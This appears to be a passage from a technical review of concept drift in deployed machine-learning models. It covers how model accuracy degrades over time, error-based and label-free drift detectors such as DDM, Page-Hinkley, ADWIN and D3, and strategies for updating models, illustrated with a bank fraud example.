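Networks can also be overconfident on inputs far from their training data. If each unit replaces negative values with zero, then along any straight line away from the data, no unit switches on or off beyond some distance. The network's score is then linear and usually keeps growing in size, so the output probability approaches 0 or 1. If a software update began recording payments in cents instead of euros, every amount would be 100 times larger, and the network might give near-certain predictions for payments unlike any in its training data.

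A frozen network can also lose accuracy because its stored normalization statistics become outdated. Batch normalization subtracts a mean from a unit's values and divides by a standard deviation. It calculates both from each batch during training, but a frozen network typically uses stored averages from training. If the inputs shift, the stored mean no longer centres the values, and later layers may receive values they rarely received in training.

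Refreshing the statistics does not always help, though. If a faulty sensor adds a constant to every reading, subtracting the new mean repairs the input. But suppose the means of x₀ and x₁ both rise to 0.5 in the earlier example while the true boundary stays at x₀ + x₁ = 0. A network that kept the old means would make no errors, while one that subtracted the new means would in effect move its boundary to x₀ + x₁ = 1 and misclassify 26% of examples.

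Finally, a network's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls. The distribution of a frozen network's outputs depends only on P(X), so real drift that does not change P(X) cannot change the network's average confidence. Suppose the network in the moving-boundary example outputs the probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(x₀+x₁))). When the boundary moves to b = 1, examples with a sum between 0.5 and 1 make up 12% of the stream. The network misclassifies all of them with more than 99% confidence.

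### Ageing across many models and datasets

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) tested four kinds of model (ridge regression, random forest, XGBoost and a neural network) on 32 datasets. They ran 20,000 simulated deployments. In each one, they trained a model on one year of data before a random date and tested it after a random delay. They measured ageing as the later mean squared error divided by the error at training time. They chose datasets without abrupt changes and models that predicted well at first.

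Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. This figure doesn't measure how much performance degraded, and the pairs were far from independent, since 15 of the 32 datasets were flight delays at US airports and 11 were stock prices.

Vela and colleagues found that some models of hospital traffic and weather had almost the same error for several years. On one dataset, a neural network was accurate for a year and then deteriorated, while ridge regression remained accurate. They conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift and that its causes lie in the models. The claim that ageing is separate from drift seems too strong, because a frozen model's risk cannot change while P(X,Y) stays the same, apart from sampling noise. But their comparison shows that the same drift can reduce one model's accuracy and not another's.

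Errors sometimes rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, even in airport and hospital data with no visible seasonal pattern. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its error varied much more with the seasons and reached higher peaks. Its accuracy presumably recovered when the weather again resembled that of its training months. Anyone who tested such a network only in its worst season would overestimate how much accuracy it had permanently lost.

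### Images, text and medical records

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, assembled a benchmark of real data with timestamps. They trained networks on an early period and compared their scores on held-out data from that period with their scores on later data. These are the results for ordinary training:

| Task | Score on training period | Score on later data |
|---|---|---|
| Sex from yearbook portrait (accuracy) | 98.0% | 79.5% |
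| Land use from satellite image (accuracy) | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Hospital readmission (accuracy) | 73.0% | 61.3% |
| Death in hospital (area under ROC curve) | 90.9% | 72.9% |
| News topic from headline (accuracy) | 79.4% | 70.4% |
| Field of research from paper title (accuracy) | 53.8% | 45.9% |

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in this table average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores.

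These results can't show how common ageing is, because Yao and colleagues included only datasets with a substantial drop in performance. They left out a rainfall task on which a network scored 46.1% on later months, compared with 47.6% when its training data covered all the months. They also left out a drug-discovery task with a much larger drop, because its drift was too sudden for a benchmark of gradual change.

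Even the yearbook network's accuracy did not decline steadily. The network was trained on portraits from before 1970, but it classified portraits from 1991–1996 more accurately than those from 1981–1986. Iovine and colleagues suggest that later portraits are harder to classify by sex, citing a two-dimensional map in which the classes increasingly overlap. This is weak evidence, because classes that overlap in two dimensions may still be separable in higher dimensions.

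Holzinger and Colletti used the same portraits to compare architectures. Two convolutional networks were about 92.8% accurate on portraits from the final period of their training data, and lost almost 14 points on later years. A small network without convolutions started at 69.3% and lost 7.1 points. Pretrained image encoders, with fixed weights and a new output layer trained for the task, lost between 7.9 and 10.4 points.

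Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the architectures that fit a period best degrade fastest. This is true in percentage points, but the more accurate networks also started further above the 50% or so that guessing would score on this task. The convolutional networks lost about 32% of their advantage over guessing, compared with about 37% for the small network. The convolutional networks also remained far more accurate on average, at about 79% compared with 62%, although the gap closed in the most distant years. Network size may also explain the faster decline, because the smallest networks in several families declined less than the larger ones.

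The ranking also depends on the task. When the networks sorted research papers into seven fields, most lost about 3 points of area under the ROC curve over the following years. The pretrained language encoder DeBERTa-v3 was the most stable model at predicting star ratings from product reviews, but it lost 6.5 points on the research papers.

### Tabular data

*TabReD* (Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues, 2024) studied eight industrial datasets, with tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. It compared test sets from later dates with random test sets of the same size. Models generally scored worse on later data, and their scores varied more between training runs. XGBoost's lead over simple neural networks also shrank on later data for most of the datasets, so a random split could lead a company to choose the wrong model.

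Some of the staleness begins before deployment. Networks are often trained on older data and validated on the most recent data, so they never train on the examples closest to their future inputs. In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) kept the validation and test sets the same and varied the gap between the training data and the test period. A smaller gap gave lower losses around the date of deployment. They also found that trends and seasonal cycles in the raw data faded in the networks' deeper layers. Adding the date as an input, encoded as periodic functions and a trend, improved predictions.

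### Language models after their training data end

A language model learns from text up to some date and then answers questions about a world that keeps changing. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained three-billion-parameter models on 114 monthly web crawls from 2013 to 2024, in chronological order. They tested successive versions on text from earlier, current and later months, and each version is in effect a frozen network when tested on later months.

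Their measure is a model's log perplexity minus that of a reference model trained on all the months together. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts text worse. Subtracting the reference helps to separate staleness from differences in difficulty between months. The table shows results for models that simply trained on each new month.

| Test text | Same month | Later months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
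| General web pages | −0.011 | 0.145 | 0.156 |
| News sites | −0.001 | 0.099 | 0.100 |
| Stack Overflow answers on programming | 0.045 | 0.142 | 0.097 |
| Documentation for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.175 | 0.177 |
| Documentation for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.065 | −0.005 |
| Answers to mathematics questions | 0.030 | 0.013 | −0.017 |

A difference of 0.156 means perplexity was about 17% higher. Ageing was worst for PyTorch, a software library that appeared in 2016 and changed quickly. The older library NumPy and mathematics showed essentially no ageing. Web crawls from before 2016 were the most useful for mathematics, so a model lost little there if its training data ended early.

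Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, isolated the effect of age more directly. They trained a separate 411-million-parameter network on each year of three collections of web text. For each year's text, they compared the loss of networks trained on other years with that of the network trained on that year. The excess loss grew smoothly with the gap in years, and it was larger on text from after the training year than on text from before it. Changes in how the crawler sampled the web may explain some of this, particularly in 2017, when it began to cover many more sites.

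Current commercial models do not always do worse on newer material. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found that accuracy was lower on newer material when the models predicted citations in scientific papers, but higher when they answered questions about news articles. For 19 open models tested on 12 datasets, the most recent year's score predicted the next year's better than any older score did. Using it instead of the average over all past years reduced the prediction error by about a third.

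A model can score lower on recent test questions for reasons other than its training cutoff. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), nine language models scored 6 to 24 points lower on the newest puzzles than on puzzles from 2020 or earlier. But for three of them, including Grok 4.7, which dropped 24 points, the stated training data extended past the date of the newest puzzles, so a training cutoff can't have caused their drops. Harder puzzles are a plausible cause.

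Memorisation further complicates the comparison, because a model that was trained on old test questions starts with an inflated score. *Test of Time* (2025) tested models on the same research papers with two kinds of question: multi-step questions written by another language model, and passages from the original text with missing words to fill in. For papers published after the training cutoff, accuracy did not fall on the multi-step questions but visibly fell on the missing-word questions. Whether the same models appeared to lose accuracy could therefore depend on how much familiarity with the exact wording helped them answer.

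## How drift detectors work

A frozen network's confidence can stay high while its accuracy falls, so its operator needs another way to notice drift. A drift detector raises an alarm when recent data or errors differ enough from earlier ones. Detectors that track the model's errors must wait for labels. Others use only the inputs, or what the network computes from them, so they can respond once enough new inputs arrive.

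### Four stages

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, divide a detector's work into four stages. The detector selects examples to compare, usually an older reference window and a recent window. It summarises each window, for instance as a mean or a histogram, and then measures how much the summaries differ. Finally, it converts the difference to a scale on which a threshold can be set, often a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing had changed. The last stage is needed because two samples from the same distribution never match exactly, and small samples differ more than large ones.

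The choice of reference window affects which drifts the detector can find. In an earlier example, the mean of the log payment amount rose by 0.2 standard deviations a day for ten days. A detector that compares each day with the day before would only find a difference of 0.2. One that keeps day 0 as its reference would find a difference of 2 by day 10, but it would keep raising alarms after the bank retrained its model, unless someone reset the reference.

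A drift detector can use a trained model as its reference instead of a stored set of examples. The model implicitly represents the patterns in its training data, so a rise in its errors indicates that new data no longer fit those patterns.

### Three detectors that track errors

Let e be 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Suppose a network gets 10% of examples wrong for a long time, until drift raises its error rate to 36%. This is the same increase, Δe = 0.26, that moving the boundary to b = 1 caused in the previous section.

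The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which João Gama and three coauthors published in 2004, treats the error rate like the defect rate of a production line. After t labelled examples it computes the error rate p so far and its standard deviation:

$$s_t=\sqrt{\frac{p_t(1-p_t)}{t}}.$$

DDM stores the values of p and s from the moment when their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It then applies two limits:

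$$\text{warning: } p_t+s_t\ge p_{\min}+2s_{\min},\qquad \text{drift: } p_t+s_t\ge p_{\min}+3s_{\min}.$$

At the warning level, the system starts training a replacement model, which takes over if the error reaches the drift level. After 1,000 examples with 10% errors, s_min is about 0.0095, so the drift level is about 0.128. If the error rate then jumps to 36%, the average path of p + s crosses that level after 78 more examples. If the jump comes after 10,000 stable examples instead, the crossing takes 235 more examples, because p averages over the whole period and new errors change it very little. For this reason, a variant called RDDM periodically discards old examples.

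DDM also responds slowly to gradual drift. Its successor, EDDM, instead measures the average number of examples between errors, p′, and the standard deviation of that number, s′. According to Khan and Sadaoui, EDDM signals drift when p′ + 2s′ falls below 90% of its highest past value, and it is more prone than DDM to false alarms on noisy data.

The Page-Hinkley test, which goes back to work by Page in 1954, accumulates excess error:

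$$m_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\big(e_i-\bar e_i-\delta\big),\qquad \text{alarm when } m_t-\min_{i\le t}m_i>\lambda.$$

Here ē is the mean error up to that example, δ is a small tolerance, and λ is the threshold. While the error rate is stable, the total falls by δ per example on average. If ē stayed at its old value after the drift, each new example would add Δe − δ on average, so the delay would be roughly

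$$\frac{\lambda}{\Delta e-\delta}=\frac{50}{0.26-0.01}=200\text{ examples}$$

for λ = 50 and δ = 0.01. In fact ē rises too, because it includes the new errors. The delay is about 223 examples if the drift follows 1,000 stable ones, and about 361 if it follows only 200.

A rise in error smaller than the tolerance δ triggers an alarm only by chance. The gift-card scam doubled the error of a rule that labels every payment genuine, but only from 0.2% to 0.4%, a rise of 0.002, which is well below a δ of 0.01. Lowering δ to 0.001 would make the scam detectable, but the formula then gives a delay of 50,000 payments, or half a month of payments for that bank.

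ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent errors and considers every way to split it into an older part and a newer part. Bifet and Gavaldà introduced it in 2007. If the parts contain n₀ and n₁ examples and n = n₀ + n₁, the simplest version of the test drops the older part when the two mean errors differ by more than

$$\varepsilon_{\text{cut}}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\alpha}},\qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1}.$$

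The parameter α limits the chance of a false cut at each step, and the factor n inside the logarithm compensates for testing many splits. The window grows while the error is stable and shrinks after a change, so nobody has to choose its length in advance. The examples left in the window after a cut are also a natural set for retraining. In practice, ADWIN usually uses a tighter bound that accounts for the variance of the errors, and it checks only some of the splits to save time.

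The table shows how many labelled examples each detector needs after a rise in error. The calculation uses the average path of the errors and ignores chance fluctuations, with λ = 50, δ = 0.01 and α = 0.002.

| Error rate | Stable examples before the rise | DDM | Page-Hinkley | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 36% | 1,000 | 78 | 223 | 122 |
| 10% to 36% | 10,000 | 235 | 202 | 127 |
| 10% to 15% | 10,000 | 1,390 | 1,360 | 5,260 |

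ADWIN's detection delay grows roughly with 1/Δe², so it detects large changes in error faster than small ones. With only 1,000 stable examples for comparison, the bound never falls below about 0.096, so ADWIN would almost certainly miss a lasting five-point rise in error.

All these delays are measured in labelled examples, so the wait for labels adds to them. The bank's investigators could label 200 payments in two days, but only the riskiest ones, which reveal little about the frauds the model misses.

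### False alarms and delay

The three settings also imply different false alarm rates, so the table does not show which detector is best. DDM can be quick partly because its limits are easy to cross by chance. It usually waits for 30 examples before it tests. At a 10% error rate, those 30 have a 4% chance of containing no errors. p_min and s_min are then both zero, so the next error triggers an alarm.

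For Page-Hinkley, the trade-off has an approximate formula. Suppose that the old error rate is known, and treat the total as Brownian motion, a continuous random walk. The average number of examples between false alarms is then

$$T\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\delta^2}\left(e^{2\delta\lambda/\sigma^2}-1-\frac{2\delta\lambda}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where σ² is the variance of a single error, here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09.

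| Threshold λ | Delay after a 26-point rise | Average examples between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2,700 |
| 25 | 100 | 110,000 |
| 50 | 200 | 30 million |

The delay grows in proportion to the threshold λ, while the time between false alarms grows almost exponentially. A moderately high threshold should therefore prevent many false alarms for a modest increase in delay. False alarms are more frequent in real streams than the formula predicts, because it assumes independent errors. When thieves use a stolen card several times, errors come in clusters, and a cluster can push the total over the threshold without any drift.

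The largest recent comparison found much worse performance than this calculation suggests. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then introduced one change at a random point, and repeated this 50 times. For abrupt drift, they counted an alarm as correct if it came within 500 to 2,500 examples of the change, depending on the dataset. For each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six.

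In one test, every example of a chosen class abruptly received the label of another class. The best detector, SEED, had an F1 score of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADWIN and 0.09 for both DDM and Page-Hinkley. GMA caught at least 97% of drifts across the tests, but only 5–8% of its alarms were correct, so most retraining prompted by its alarms would be unnecessary.

These scores depend heavily on the model. The main experiments used a Hoeffding tree, a decision tree that grows as examples arrive, and its learning may have reduced errors before some detectors could respond. Page-Hinkley's poor results seem to reflect a poor match between detector and model more than the "fundamental limitations" that Cerqueira and colleagues suggest. In their own test on electricity prices with swapped labels, Page-Hinkley scored 0.02 with the Hoeffding tree and 0.78 with OzaBoost, an ensemble method.

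### Prediction uncertainty

Recording only whether a prediction was right discards information. If a network's probability for the true class falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the prediction is still right, but something has changed. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, therefore track

$$u_i=1-f_{y_i}(x_i),$$

where f is the probability the model gives to the true class y. In this example, u rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while the error stays at 0.

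The detector PUDD splits the recent stream at every possible point and builds a histogram of u for each side. One bin contains all the wrong predictions, and the others divide the correct ones. A chi-square test then checks whether the two histograms differ. Although it measures uncertainty, PUDD needs labels, because u depends on the true class.

Lu and colleagues prove that identical histograms imply equal error rates, but that the converse does not hold. They conclude that u is at least as sensitive a signal as the error rate. This is true of exact distributions, but with a finite sample, a test that covers many bins can be worse at finding a change that affects only the number of errors. PUDD also tests many split points without adjusting its threshold for the number of tests, which makes false alarms more likely.

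The main experiments measured the accuracy of models that adapted after alarms, not detection delay or the number of false alarms. With models that trained continuously, PUDD came first against seven older detectors in 17 of 24 combinations of dataset and classifier. However, Lu and colleagues ran PUDD at three thresholds and counted a win for any of them; the best single threshold came first in 8. These results are some evidence that PUDD is useful, but they cannot establish that it detects drift earlier, and whether alarms improve accuracy at all is a separate question.

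### Comparing inputs without labels

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of examples could have come from the same distribution. For a single input, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test computes F(x), the share of examples with a value of at most x, in each window. It then takes the largest gap between the two curves:

$$d=\sup_x\big|F_{\text{new}}(x)-F_{\text{old}}(x)\big|.$$

With 500 examples in each window and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the gap must exceed about 0.086 to trigger an alarm. For a normally distributed input, that corresponds to a mean shift of about 0.22 standard deviations. The bank's network has 18 inputs, and testing each at the 5% level would produce frequent false alarms. Dividing the 5% among the 18 tests raises the required gap to 0.115 and the shift to about 0.29 standard deviations.

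Testing inputs one at a time also misses changes in how they relate to each other. If large payments used to happen by day and now happen by night, the distributions of amount and time could each stay the same. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole examples instead. It uses a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two examples are:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\overline{k(\text{old},\text{old})}+\overline{k(\text{new},\text{new})}-2\,\overline{k(\text{old},\text{new})}.$$

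The bars denote averages over all pairs. If the two windows have the same distribution, examples are about as similar across windows as within them, and the result is close to zero. To set a threshold, the detector repeatedly shuffles the examples between the windows and checks how often a random division gives a value as large as the original, which takes a lot of computation.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old examples from new ones. Hinder and colleagues explain that this works because a stream has drift exactly when the data and time are statistically dependent, so an example carries some information about its date. D3 (Gözüaçık and colleagues, 2019) labels one window "old" and the other "new" and trains a logistic regression to separate them. It needs no labels from the task itself. An area under the ROC curve near 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell the windows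 apart, and D3 signals drift when the area passes a threshold.

If one normally distributed input shifts by one standard deviation, a classifier can reach an area under the ROC curve of at most 0.76. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 would miss such shifts when they are smaller than about 0.74 standard deviations. Logistic regression would also miss the swap between day and night payments because it separates the windows with a flat boundary, but a decision tree could find it.

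### Hidden-layer activations

Comparing images by their raw pixels is slow, and many pixel changes are irrelevant to the task. A network's hidden layers already pick out features that matter for its predictions. *DeepStreamCE* (Chambers, Gaber and Abdallah, 2020) uses activations, the values of hidden units, to recognise images from classes that a network was not trained on.

Shang, Zhang and Lu, in *Concept drift detection based on radial distance*, proposed a cheaper method in 2025. For each class, it chooses a reference point B in the space of one layer's activations. For units that respond strongly to the class, B lies at twice their highest activation, and for the rest it lies at their mean. The method then reduces every example to one number, the distance between its activations z and the reference point:

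$$d=\lVert z-B\rVert.$$

Since B is far from the data only along the strongly responding units, d changes mostly when those units do. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares recent distances with earlier ones, separately for each class the network predicts. The detector doesn't need to store images or true labels.

Shang and colleagues gradually distorted handwritten images of the digit 3. The test signalled drift when the images had rotated by about 5.5 degrees and the network was still about 98% accurate. It also signalled drift at 98.7% accuracy as the images lost saturation, and at 97.5% as a growing patch was erased. They describe this as detecting drift before performance drops sharply. It is an early warning only if the distortion gets worse, since a camera that stays tilted by 5.5 degrees causes only a very small drop in accuracy.

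They then distorted photographs of cars and counted alarms over 100 windows, using three larger networks. Their method raised the most alarms, or tied for the most, in 28 of 36 comparisons with MMD and an older nearest-neighbour method. On film reviews, it found fewer drifts than most of the other methods when 5% of the examples changed, but the most when 12% did. It took 0.2 seconds, while the others took 8 seconds to 11 minutes.

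The speed is impressive, but every window in these counts contained drift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have scored 100. Shang and colleagues do not report how often their detector raised an alarm on unchanged data.

A stream can also contain a class that the network has no output for. Shang, Zhang and Lu (2025), in *Novelty-aware concept drift detection for neural networks*, use the same distance to distinguish this from other drift. They remove the examples with the largest distances, compare the rest with the reference, and attribute the change to a new class if the two match.

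### The limit on label-free detection

The gift-card scam made gift-card payments riskier but left the input distribution, P(X), unchanged. A label-free detector receives only the inputs, so its chance of raising an alarm depends only on P(X). Drift that leaves P(X) unchanged doesn't affect that chance, whatever test the detector uses.

Hidden activations don't help, because a frozen network computes them from x alone, and neither does more data. Getting round the limit requires either labels or another input that changes with the scam, such as the age of the recipient's account.

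Cerqueira and colleagues tested ABCD(X), a detector that compares only inputs. Its F1 score was 0.98 when they abruptly reordered the input features, but 0.0 when they swapped class labels and left the inputs unchanged. STUDD, another detector that doesn't use labels, scored 0.11 on swapped labels. It tracks how well a second model imitates the classifier. The classifier kept learning from labels, so the swap could affect STUDD indirectly by changing the classifier's predictions. A frozen network doesn't learn from new labels, so the swap couldn't affect STUDD this way.

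A detector that monitors P(X) can also raise an alarm over a harmless change. In the previous section, a shift in two inputs did no harm to a network that had learned the true boundary everywhere, but it raised the error to 25% for a network that had learned the boundary only near its training data. The best linear classifier would separate the old examples from the new ones with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, so D3 would raise an alarm for both networks.

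The input change is the same for both networks, so a test on P(X) alone cannot distinguish the harmless case from the harmful one. If the boundary had moved to b = 1 instead, both networks would misclassify about 26% of inputs, and D3's expected score would be 0.5.

### Testing for harm

Some recent methods try to raise an alarm only when drift makes the model noticeably worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, define harm through the running risk, the model's average risk since deployment:

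$$\bar R_t=\frac1t\sum_{j=1}^{t}R_j.$$

A shift is harmful if the running risk exceeds the risk before deployment, R₀, by more than a tolerance ε_tol. Since neither risk is known exactly, the method computes an upper bound U₀ on R₀ and a lower bound L_t on the running risk. It raises an alarm when

$$L_t>U_0+\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}.$$

The lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so checking it every day does not inflate the false-alarm rate. An operator can limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm to, say, 5%. This caution makes the detector less sensitive. Suppose a model errs on 10% of 1,000 calibration examples. A standard bound that fails with probability 2.5% puts U₀ at 14.3%. With a tolerance of five points, the detector raises no alarm until the lower bound on the running risk passes 19.3%.

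To tighten the bounds, the method combines a few true labels with many predicted ones. Another model, or the deployed model itself, supplies labels for the unlabelled examples. The estimate for one period is

$$\hat R=\eta\,\hat R_{\text{unlabelled}}^{\text{predicted}}+\hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{true}}-\eta\,\hat R_{\text{labelled}}^{\text{predicted}},$$

where η controls how much the predicted labels count. Suppose η = 1 and the predicted labels imply an error rate of 6% on 10,000 unlabelled examples. On 200 labelled examples, they imply 7%, but the true rate is 11%. The estimate is 6 + 11 − 7 = 10%. The labelled examples correct the bias in the predicted labels, so poor predictions make the estimate less precise but not wrong on average.

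Because the method averages over all the time since deployment, it reacts slowly when a model has performed well for a long time. If the error rate is 10% for a year and then jumps to 36%, the running average takes almost three months to rise by five points, even if every error is known. An operator could restart the average each month, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

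*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* describes two methods that use other signals. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the first one's errors. The method from Prinster and colleagues (2025) adapts to mild changes in the inputs and raises an alarm at harmful ones. An error estimator that receives only inputs would still miss the gift-card scam, because its estimates would be the same before and after. Zhang and colleagues point out that guarantees for fully label-free methods depend on assumptions about the model's calibration that are hard to check.

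Their own guarantee doesn't depend on that assumption, but it requires the labelled examples to be a random sample of current data, which the bank's quick labels are not. To use the method as intended, the bank would also have to investigate some randomly chosen payments. Because only one payment in 500 is fraudulent, most of those investigations would find no fraud.

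## How models are updated after deployment

When a model's accuracy falls, its operator has to decide which old examples and weights to keep. Old examples are still correct after virtual drift, but real drift makes some of them misleading, and the operator often cannot tell which kind has occurred when an update is due.

### Retraining on stored data

The conventional way to update a deployed model is to train a new version from scratch, according to *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). The bank could do this every month on all the labelled payments it has stored. Keeping the old examples is reasonable if the drift is virtual, but after real drift they dilute the new ones. For example, the gift-card scam raised the fraud rate on the affected payments from 1.1% to 3.1%. If it began in the last month of a year, a model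 trained on the whole year would learn a rate of about 1.3%.

A recent window discards every example older than a set age, even if it is still correct. With a three-month window, the model would learn a rate of 1.8%, and with a one-month window, 3.1%. But the latest month contains only 400 frauds, and a one-month window did worse on average than never updating on the bank-transfer data described earlier.

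An engineer can also continue training from the old weights. This is usually faster, but it leaves traces of the old data in the model. *Recent Advances in Concept Drift Adaptation Methods for Deep Learning* notes that deep networks need many new examples and take a long time to update, and so describes methods that update only some of the weights. If the bank retrained only the output unit, it would adjust 65 numbers and keep the other 5,376. A few examples might be enough for this, but the output unit can only recombine features that the hidden layers already compute.

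A reset after an alarm discards the old model and the data from before the estimated change. This works well if the new concept has nothing in common with the old one, but the new model starts with very little data. In the earlier example, DDM raised its alarm 78 labelled examples after the error rate jumped, so the bank would have at most 78 examples of the new concept to train a network with 5,441 weights. A reset after a false alarm is worse, because it discards a model that was still good.

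### The learning rate as a forgetting rate

Online gradient descent stores no examples, so the weights are its only record of the past. The simplest case is a model with one adjustable number, m, that estimates the mean of x. If the loss is ½(x − m)², a gradient step is

$$m \leftarrow m+\eta(x-m)=(1-\eta)m+\eta x.$$

Each step multiplies the influence of every earlier example by 1 − η. The learning rate is therefore also a forgetting rate.

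Suppose x has a standard deviation of 1 and its mean rises by 0.01 with each example. The estimate m falls behind the mean until the average correction, η times the lag, equals the drift, so the lag settles at 0.01/η. Chance variation in x also makes m fluctuate, with a standard deviation of √(η/(2 − η)). The last column of the table combines the lag and this fluctuation into a root mean square error.

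| Learning rate η | Examples until an old example's influence halves | Lag | Noise | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.07 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.34 |

A rate of about 0.07 is best here. If the mean stopped moving, the lag would disappear and 0.01 would become the best of the three.

A plain average of the last 2/η − 1 examples has exactly the same lag and noise as the gradient method with a constant rate η. A rate of 0.01 is therefore comparable to a window of 199 examples, but doesn't require storing them. After an abrupt jump, the window contains only new data once 199 examples have arrived, while the gradient method still has 13.5% of the gap left to close.

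In conventional training, engineers often reduce the learning rate towards zero so that the weights settle. With η = 1/t, m becomes the average of all examples so far, which is analogous to retraining on all the data. In this example, the lag of m would reach 5 after 1,000 examples and keep growing.

Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui (2021), in *Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift*, derive a similar trade-off for a broad class of convex losses. Once the effect of the starting point has faded, the expected squared distance from the best weights is, up to a constant factor, at most

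$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{c}+\left(\frac{\Delta}{c\,\eta}\right)^2,$$

where σ² measures the noise in the gradients, Δ how far the best weights move per step, and c the minimum curvature of the loss. When drift is slow relative to noise, the best learning rate is proportional to (Δ/σ)^(2/3), so drift that is eight times as fast needs a rate four times as high. They also show that in this case it is faster to start with a higher rate and lower it in stages to the best value. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the formula is only a rough guide.

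### Replay of stored examples

A network trained only on recent data can lose skills it will need again. Replay reduces this catastrophic forgetting by mixing stored old examples into each new batch. In *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning*, Cossu, Giannini and colleagues (2026) contrast streaming methods, which focus on the current concept and relearn an old one if it returns, with continual learning, which tries to preserve old knowledge. They point out that forgetting is desirable when the new concept contradicts the old one.

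In the gift-card examples, replaying old payments does no harm if the only change is that new customers buy more gift cards. But if the scam has begun and half of every batch predates it, the network learns a gift-card fraud rate of 2.1% instead of 3.1%. The 2022 survey similarly criticizes one method that trains on both old and new data for converging too slowly to handle abrupt drift. Regularly replacing the oldest stored examples would help, but the buffer would then become a window of recent examples.

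### Read's argument against resets

In *Concept-drifting Data Streams are Time Series; The Case for Continuous Adaptation* (2018), Jesse Read argues that updating a model by gradient steps suits drifting streams better than detecting drift and then resetting the model. He treats the changing concept as a time series. The concept at one moment is usually close to the one just before it, so the current parameters are a good forecast of those needed next, and a reset discards them. A detector that monitors errors also reacts only after the model has made many of them.

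Resets can also require more and more computation. A reset removes a model's bias towards the old concept, but a new model trained on few examples is unreliable. Averaging many models compensates for this, so frequent resets tend to lead to larger ensembles. Gradient descent avoids the problem as long as the learning rate stays well above zero. Read expects old parameters to be useful even after abrupt drift, unless the two concepts are completely unrelated.

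He compared three methods prequentially, testing each one on every new example before training on it. The first was a nearest-neighbour method, which predicts from similar stored examples and adjusts which ones it keeps. The second was gradient descent on a linear model whose inputs included powers and products up to the third degree. The third was an Adaptive Random Forest with 100 trees. The table shows their accuracy.

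| Stream | Nearest neighbours | Gradient descent | Adaptive Random Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | 79.8% | 85.9% | 86.2% |
| Forest cover type | 93.3% | 92.6% | 93.9% |
| Synthetic, labels from a random decision tree | 78.8% | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| Synthetic, boundary that moves throughout | 96.0% | 95.1% | 93.6% |

The forest sometimes took at least ten times as long as the other methods, which supports Read's point about computational demands. The accuracy results support Read's argument less well. The forest came first on both real datasets, and nearest neighbours beat gradient descent on the steadily moving boundary, where continuous adaptation should help most.

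Read acknowledged that incremental trees remain "a powerful competitor" and that there are faster implementations than the Python one he timed. He also wanted more tests on sudden, gradual and mixed drift. His gradient method had no hidden layers, so the experiments do not show that a neural network would do as well.

### The Adaptive Random Forest

Read had helped to design the Adaptive Random Forest, which combines incremental learning with resets of individual trees. Its members are Hoeffding trees. Such a tree begins as a single leaf, which counts how often each class occurs with each input value. The tree splits a leaf on the most informative input once that input's lead over the runner-up is too large to be a likely accident. With two classes and n examples at the leaf, the lead must exceed

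$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

bits of information, where α is the accepted risk of error. At Read's setting of α = 10⁻⁷, a lead of 0.1 bits justifies a split after about 806 examples. This caution is costly when the concept moves. Even on one of his streams without drift, a single tree apparently made its first split only after about 7,000 examples, and its accuracy then jumped by 10 percentage points. A basic Hoeffding tree also never undoes a split, so it cannot fully discard an old concept.

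The forest deals with this by replacing trees. For each labelled example, it goes through these steps, which Khan and Sadaoui also outline:

1. The trees vote on the class, and trees that have been more accurate since they started count for more.
2. Each tree trains on the example with a random weight, drawn from a Poisson distribution with mean 6. Each split also considers only a random subset of the inputs. Both measures keep the trees different from one another.
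3. A separate detector for each tree, often ADWIN, checks whether that tree's errors have changed.
4. If a detector reaches a warning level, the forest starts a background tree, which learns from new examples but does not vote.
5. If the detector then reaches the stricter drift level, the background tree replaces the old one.

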